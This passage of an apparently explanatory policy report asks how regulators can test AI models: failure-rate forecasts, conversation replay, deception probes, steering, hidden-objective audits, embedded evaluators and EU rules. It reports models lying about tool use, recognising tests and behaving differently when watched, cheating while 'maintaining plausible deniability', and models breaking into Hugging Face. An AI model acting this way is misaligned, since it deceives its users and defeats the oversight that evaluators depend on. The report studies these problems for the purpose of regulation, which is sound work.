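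A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten or more is too rough to certify that a model meets a precise limit. A regulator could still use it to see that a model with no failures in 1,000 test queries is likely to fail at some point in 100,000. The method assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts are in that case.

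### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make its tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

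They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others and a forecast can get a high correlation just by putting them in roughly the right order. The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 are more informative. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

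| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its worst prediction, off by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking. In this behavior, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the live service. They estimate that perfect replay software would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

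For a regulator, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. A regulator could allow for this by multiplying every forecast by four, which would have put 19 of the 20 at or above the observed rate. But the multiplier was chosen after seeing the results, so the regulator would have to check it on the next release.

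The researchers also compared the replay with two cheaper methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not more accurate overall. It was closer in eight of the 11 cases in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a prediction is most needed. The other method uses OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before. When rates of forbidden content changed by at least the same factor, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests did so in seven.

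Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the software and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not beat the existing tests by a statistically significant margin (P = 0.13). The revised ones did (P = 0.006), though this result weakened when the researchers later corrected errors. A regulator that relied on such forecasts should require them to be registered before release.

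Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. A regulator could use the public version to check a company's own forecasts. With WildChat, however, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with agent tasks as for other behaviour. Few people used chatbots for such tasks when WildChat was collected.

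Agent tasks are hard to replay even with private data, because the model may need to edit files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original files and records of past responses. A model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to that model, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

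Replay is also unlikely to find very rare failures unless the sample is enormous. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest including more high-risk conversations and correcting for this when calculating the overall rate. That would still miss dangers that arise only when a new model can do things no earlier user thought to ask for.

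### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The main objection is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra.

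In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and only the tests it fails to recognise provide any evidence. If it recognises a fraction r of them, the number needed rises to about

3 / (p(1 − r)).

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that means about 51,000 tests if the model recognises 41% of them and three million if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. Evaluators also have to estimate r, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

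Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. According to Fortune, Anthropic said it still considered Claude Sonnet 4.5 safe even though the model had recognised tests, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Replaying real conversations is one way to make tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. GPT-5.2 also rarely raised the possibility of a test while answering replayed messages. These results are encouraging for ordinary chats, but regulators often worry most about situations that ordinary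 users never create, such as an opportunity for the model to steal its own weights. Evaluators still have to invent those situations, and a model may identify them as tests.

The other reply is to keep measuring after release. Williams and colleagues run the same graders on live conversations, which would reveal a model that had behaved well only in tests, provided the graders can detect the misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among incoming queries as an early warning. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions move outside the certified range.

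Live use also provides far more data than any test. At a million conversations a day, a failure with a rate of one in ten million will occur about once every ten days. Finding it is hard because a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of conversations will produce about 10,000 false alarms in those ten days. Monitoring also finds many failures only after they have happened, which may be acceptable when a model makes up a fact but not when it helps someone with a weapon. And a developer can't monitor copies of a model whose weights it has published.

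## Evidence from inside the model and its developer

A mechanistic evaluation examines a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, so it might reveal a danger before release even if the model recognises the tests. If researchers knew why a model refused one dangerous request, they would have better grounds for predicting whether it would refuse another.

### Whether regulators need to know how a model works

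*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark can establish that a model is safe until researchers understand how models reach their answers. The paper compares AI with cars. Engineers know which quantities matter in a crash, so they can say that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so researchers cannot tell which other situations a good test result covers.

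One study tested 11 models, with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a collection based on government rules and company policies. It presented each request in 20 ways, keeping the meaning but changing the surrounding instructions and formatting. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst presentation. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points.

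With only 160 requests, chance could account for part of a five-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the median case, however, 11 of 45 pairs of presentations differed significantly, about five times as many as chance would produce, so small changes of wording clearly matter. (Ten presentations would give 45 pairs, although the paper describes 20 presentations.) But the experiment compares versions of a test with each other, not with behaviour after release. A regulator could keep using a benchmark and respond by requiring 20 versions of every request and taking the worst score.

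The broader argument also implies a stricter standard than regulators apply in other fields. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still debate how lithium stabilises mood. Drug regulators accept such products based on controlled trials and then watch for side effects. This doesn't guarantee safety. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

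Drug trials can be useful without knowledge of how the drug works because later patients roughly resemble the trial's patients and take the same drug. AI models are harder to test this way because developers update them, attackers search for prompts that work, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Understanding how a model works would therefore help most with attacks, rare situations and models that can detect tests. It seems less necessary for ordinary use, where OpenAI forecast several failure rates fairly well without it by replaying past conversations.

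Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate applications instead of relying on benchmarks. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, would need human oversight, and auditors would examine what the systems did in real use. Lower-risk ones, such as summarising text or generating images, would need warnings and disclaimers. This could work for a hospital's diagnostic software, though someone would still have to test whether doctors catch its mistakes. It suits general-purpose models less well. Several requests in the experiment concerned smuggling and self-harm. People can ask an ordinary chatbot about both, and a disclaimer won't stop it from answering.

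### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest way to interpret them is with a probe. Researchers collect activations from answers that they have labelled honest or deceptive, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. Here h is the list of activations, and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe can then score new answers, and the researchers choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as deceptive.

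Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples and tested them in different situations, such as Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When the cut-off was set so that 1% of ordinary chat answers caused a false alarm, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about ten in every 11 alarms will be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

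A probe of this kind finds only what researchers already have examples of. Other methods split the activations into many features without using labels, or have a second AI model describe the activations in words. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's interpretability methods regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment when the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning contained none. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same summary, quotes one description of the model's activations: "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Anthropic did not see that behaviour in the final version.

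An evaluator who had only the model's written reasoning could have missed this. But an AI model that describes activations might also describe innocent behaviour as sinister, and a regulator would need to know how often that happens before treating the descriptions as evidence.

### Changing the state to see whether behaviour changes

A reading shows that some internal activity accompanies a behaviour, but not that it contributes to it. To find out, researchers can change the activity. For example, they can take the average activations on text that looks like a test and subtract the average on text that looks like real use. If v is the difference, they replace h with

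h − αv

while the model works, where α sets the strength of the change. If v captures the model's recognition of tests, the model should now behave as it would in real use.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked this method on a model they had trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. With the method applied, the model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. The researchers had calculated v before they trained the model to behave this way, so the method did not depend on having examples of the behaviour.

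In 2025, Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that suppressing signs of test recognition increased misbehaviour in some cases. That result is harder to interpret because nobody knew how the model would really behave, and because a strong change can damage a model's abilities in general. A regulator could still ask for test results with and without the change and treat a large difference as a reason for closer study. A small difference would be weaker evidence of safety, since the researchers may have changed the wrong thing.

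### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can plant a problem in a model to estimate how often audits miss such problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. With so few teams, it's hard to say how much of the difference came from interpretability and how much from the training data.

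Anthropic later gave the same kind of problem to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%, which is a miss rate of 58%. If there was a 20% chance of a hidden objective before an audit with that miss rate, and the audit found nothing, the chance would still be about 13%. Even this assumes that a real objective is as easy to find as a planted one.

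*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The AI investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts, though tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator. Success also depended a good deal on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so no single miss rate would apply to every model. For now, these results support giving auditors several kinds of access, but not making an interpretability test compulsory.

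### Proofs for very small models

For some tiny models, researchers can use the weights and an explanation of how the model works to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for 151 small models that pick the largest of several numbers. If there are four numbers, each between 0 and 63, a computer can check all 16.8 million inputs, but a proof that uses the model's mechanism takes less computation because it can cover many inputs at once.

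The researchers compared 102 ways to construct a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave stronger guarantees. Small errors that the explanation did not cover added up and weakened the guarantee. Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

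These proofs are very far from applicable to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts. Also, nobody has written an exact definition of a harmful answer like the one that exists for the largest of four numbers.

A probe comes closest to giving a regulator a pass mark, since it already produces a score and a cut-off. But a probe fitted to one model generally won't work on another, whose activations have different meanings. So the regulator would have to approve a procedure for building and checking probes, and would need error rates from many models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says interpretability may improve capability assessments in future.

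### Access to the developer

Probes and changes to activations require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

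A developer's ordinary records can be as revealing as its model's activations. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins of similar severity.

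Embedded evaluation would make this sort of access routine. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions.

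Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't end their access.

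Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a voluntary scheme in which companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. Anthropic's paid embedded evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

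The AI Office has started to work on these questions. In July 2026 it discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In January 2027 it will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation. Proposed questions include which records evaluators should see, how long they should stay, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and when a company may remove or delay findings. The workshop may also consider rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. This would be sensible because evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions.

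Evaluators could also assess a whole company at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment (aims that conflict with the developer's) than studying a single model when it goes on sale. A company can give a model access to its internal systems well before the public can use the model.

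Embedded evaluation lacks most of the advantages of a simple benchmark. A rival company or a court cannot easily repeat it, and two competent teams may disagree about the same records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A regulator could reserve the more demanding levels for the few developers whose models pose the greatest risk.

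### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It first claims that the models were unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then addresses how likely the models were to be misaligned and whether safeguards would stop them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, reports that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low".

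In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

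This fairly light review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access for a second review, of the risk that models will automate AI research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence,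 and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

METR's reasoning makes capability tests more important to a regulator, but it also shows how temporary their reassurance can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail, for an overall risk of 0.05%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall risk becomes 2.5%. A regulator that acts at 1% would have approved the first model and should restrict the second, though both are equally likely to be misaligned.

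That change could come quickly. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models' time horizon would have grown by more than 80% between mid-July and the publication of the October review. The tests that should detect such a change are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. The argument also depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the models' abilities.

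A regulator that accepts limited capability as a reason for release should therefore give the approval an expiry date. It could also require the developer to state in advance which test result would invalidate that reason, and to start gathering evidence about the model's propensities before that result occurs. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence suggest that gathering such evidence will take longer than running another capability test.

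## Moving from one test to another

If an approval expires, the regulator needs a good test to use when the developer reapplies. By then, models may have become too capable for the test that supported the first approval. A regulator can start with a simple test and replace it later if the law allows the change and someone builds the replacement in time.

### Amending the EU's threshold

In the European Commission's text, Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without the EU's lawmakers passing a new one. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

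The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid.

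This is slow compared with the six-monthly revisions that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Suppose the Commission collects benchmark results in early January and needs four months to draft the act and consult experts. The act would take effect between August and November, unless both institutions said earlier that they would not object. By then the next revision would be due.

The Commission could instead use a delegated act to set the method and let a group of experts update the list of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest having such a group oversee the selection. It is unclear how much of the decision the Commission could hand over, and a company might well go to court if a new list put it in the stricter class.

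Each revision would cover the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions for running the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the new threshold between the weakest model that still counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest model that does not. They also recommend that any policy based on their method allow a better one to replace it. Article 51 seems to permit this, because it refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and doesn't require benchmarks.

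A regulator should decide in advance what a new evaluation must do to replace the current benchmarks. It could promise to switch once the new evaluation had forecast a stated outcome more accurately than the benchmarks, on models released after both were finished. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to support whichever test suited their latest model.

### Retesting a modified model

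Developers also change their models between revisions of the test. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) addresses when a modified model has changed so much that the law should treat it as new. The study, also in the Joint Research Centre's collection, uses the same four abilities as the proposed test for general-purpose models.

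Their preferred method adds up the changes in the four ability scores:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a is the original model's score on each ability and b is the modified model's. If the scores go from (4.0, 3.8, 3.9, 3.7) to (4.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3), the distance is 0.8. Taking only the largest single change would give 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it counts every change and successive changes in the same direction add up.

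Suppose a distance of 0.5 makes a model new. If the regulator compared each version only with the one before, a developer could release ten updates that each raise one ability by 0.1, and none would reach the threshold. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully tested, which would put the sixth update over the threshold.

The other direct method compares the two models' answers question by question. Its measure, CAPA, corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa, but uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer. In a simpler case, two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, the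 similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71.

The two methods can give different results, because a modified model may get different questions right and still have the same ability scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because general-purpose models do many kinds of task, and a comparison of individual answers depends heavily on which benchmarks the testers choose.

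This preference could lead a regulator to miss dangerous changes to a model. Extra training in virology, for example, could make a model more dangerous while barely changing its four general abilities. Training that removes a model's refusals could change its propensities without changing its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk can change in this way and suggest adding a profile of propensities, which they leave for future work. Until someone develops one, it would be sensible to add a short set of safety tests after every modification.

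Full testing after every update is a burden, so the researchers also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data that went into the modification. To validate a proxy, researchers would apply one technique at several strengths to several models and measure how much the ability scores changed. For example, they could store a model's weights with less and less numerical precision, which saves memory but can reduce performance. Each technique needs its own study because the same amount of compute can have very different effects, and in particular, removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

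Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee how much future training will change a model's behaviour, so a regulator cannot simply approve a year of updates at once.

Better prompts and new tools can improve a model's performance without changing the model, and Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count them as modifications. Better tools alone greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance at exploiting software flaws. A regulator would therefore need to retest models at fixed intervals as well as after modifications.

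### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU has already had to delay some of its AI rules, partly because technical standards were not ready. These rules cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, not general-purpose models, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

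Standards turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission requested standards, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply, so the authorities have to prove that it doesn't.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. According to the European Parliament Research Service, the standards bodies missed both deadlines. In April 2025 they told Euronews that the work would run into 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If a public consultation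 on a draft went well, the bodies could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The late standards were therefore one of several causes of the postponement. The Digital Omnibus also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

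Politics also played a part in the delay, which was included in a package of measures to reduce the cost of EU digital rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records that several business representatives had asked for a new timetable, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by large technology firms and of concerns in Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU was not backing down from its rules and only wanted the standards and guidelines to be ready first.

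The Commission's original proposal fitted that explanation better than the final law does. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and the rules for products after twelve months. The dates now in the law were only the latest possible start dates in the proposal. According to Out-Law, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates hoping to make the timetable clearer. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 January 2027, the hiring rules would have applied from July under the proposal, but under the final law they would still not apply until December.

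Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so such an early start was unlikely. The delay was needed mostly because standards were missing, but it will not end early if they are published, because its dates are fixed.

Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission argued that the changes were technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of the harm from the delay to compare with the savings.

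A regulator of general-purpose models could easily repeat this mistake by requiring validated evaluations that nobody has built. It would be safer to start with a simple test that companies can already run, and keep it in force until its replacement is ready.

### What tests cost

Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow $1,000 or three days' work for a benchmark run, but that covers only running an existing benchmark. Building one costs far more. In an article for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

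A trial costs about as much as a new benchmark, but testers can reuse the benchmark. Running a $2.9 million benchmark on 100 models at $1,000 each costs $30,000 per model in total. If the benchmark stops being useful after only ten models, the cost rises to $291,000 per model. Righetti argues that much of the value of biology benchmarks came from showing that models were worse than experts. Models now surpass experts within months, which brings the annual costs of benchmarks and trials closer together.

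Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, designing and piloting the laboratory tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. A second trial should be quicker to set up because the team has learned a lot, but a regulator that wanted one for every new model would soon run out of skilled staff. The trials would also take too long, since companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was under way.

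### Two trials a year

Righetti proposes running thorough trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trial results would show how far to trust those benchmarks. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants access to one more model costs little.

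To illustrate the possible savings, suppose that developers release 40 advanced models a year and each model is run on six benchmarks, at $1,000 per run.

| Plan | Benchmarks | Trials | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate trial for every model | None | 40 × $1.9 million | $76 million |
| Benchmarks for all, two pooled trials | 40 × 6 × $1,000 | 2 × $1.9 million | About $4 million |

The second plan saves $72 million a year, but the benchmarks will miss some dangerous models. If they miss one in ten, and five of the 40 models are dangerous, the regulator will miss one every two years on average. If separate trials would catch them all, the regulator would pay an extra $144 million for each additional dangerous model it caught. If only one of the 40 is dangerous, the price rises to $720 million.

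Either price could be worth paying if a model raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, because that would add $1 billion in expected damage. The expense probably would not be justified for a model that only made minor fraud a little easier.

However, real trials can also miss dangerous models. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate. If the five dangerous models had effects of that size, 40 separate trials like it would miss about three of them a year, while the benchmarks would miss one every two years. The regulator would do better to spend part of the $72 million on making the two pooled trials much larger.

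The pooled trials also need to include some models that passed the benchmarks. If only models with worrying scores enter, the regulator can find false alarms but not dangerous models that the benchmarks missed. Even with a good selection, checking the assumed miss rate will take years. By the 3/p rule, the benchmarks would have to flag about 30 dangerous models in a row before the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, which would take six years at five dangerous models a year.

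Another drawback of pooling is that it measures only the models' combined effect. If participants can choose among several models, as in the Active Site trial, a reassuring result would apply to the whole set, but a worrying one would not show which model was responsible. To find out, researchers would need a separate group for each model, and the extra participants would reduce the savings.

Righetti's plan applies only where a company can meaningfully reverse its release decision. For example, if a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards. With a trial every six months, a model that the benchmarks had missed would go three months on average before the next trial began, and that trial might take another two months. Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if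 the stakes are very high.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, so a model whose weights will be published should have its trial before release. If four of the 40 models were open-weight, separate trials for them would add $7.6 million and bring the budget to just under $12 million. That is still less than a sixth of the cost of testing every model separately, but the developers of those four would have to wait months to release them.

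The plan also depends on safeguards being ready when a trial finds a problem. Righetti notes that recent filters for questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Companies should build safeguards early and decide in advance which trial result would make them turn the safeguards on. Using the filters early would also give companies time to adjust them to block fewer harmless scientific questions.

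### Europe's new car test

European car regulators have completely replaced one test with another. For many years they measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory procedure called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Technicians controlled the temperature and followed a fixed pattern of speeds, so different laboratories could get comparable results. Like a benchmark, the procedure was easy to repeat but was only a proxy for fuel consumption and emissions on the road.

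The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel consumption that drivers had recorded on a German website, spritmonitor.de. The gap is

(emissions on the road − official emissions) / official emissions.

ICCT (2014) found that the gap had grown from around 7% in 2001 to around 30% in 2013. ICCT (2024) compared the old test with its replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP):

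| Year | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEDC | 32.7% |
| 2018 | WLTP | 7.7% |
| 2022 | WLTP | 14.1% |

Drivers who record their fuel use on a website may not be typical, but that matters less for the trend than for the level, unless the kind of driver who uses the site has changed.

ICCT researchers had expected the new test to halve the gap, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, and at first it removed about three quarters of it. But they had also warned that new loopholes could let the gap grow again, and it did. Official emissions fell by about 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, while on-road emissions fell by only 2.3%, according to the ICCT. The new test did little to slow the gap's growth, which was about 1.9 percentage points a year under the old test between 2001 and 2013 and about 1.6 under the new one.

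The EU phased in the new test, making it compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 (Öko-Institut, *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*) and for all new cars with combustion engines in September 2018 (Vehicle Certification Agency, 2021). Small vans followed the same timetable, and larger ones had an extra year (European Commission regulation, 2017).

Each manufacturer had a legal target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars, based on the old test. A car could get a higher figure on the new test without emitting any more on the road, so another regulation from the European Commission (2017) set out a method for relating results on the two tests. Manufacturers ran the new test, and a computer tool called CO2MPAS estimated what the car would have scored on the old one. The aim was "comparable stringency", meaning that the change of test should not accidentally tighten or loosen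 the targets.

The EU also had to translate the targets themselves into new units, and this created an opportunity for gaming. In simplified form, the translation was

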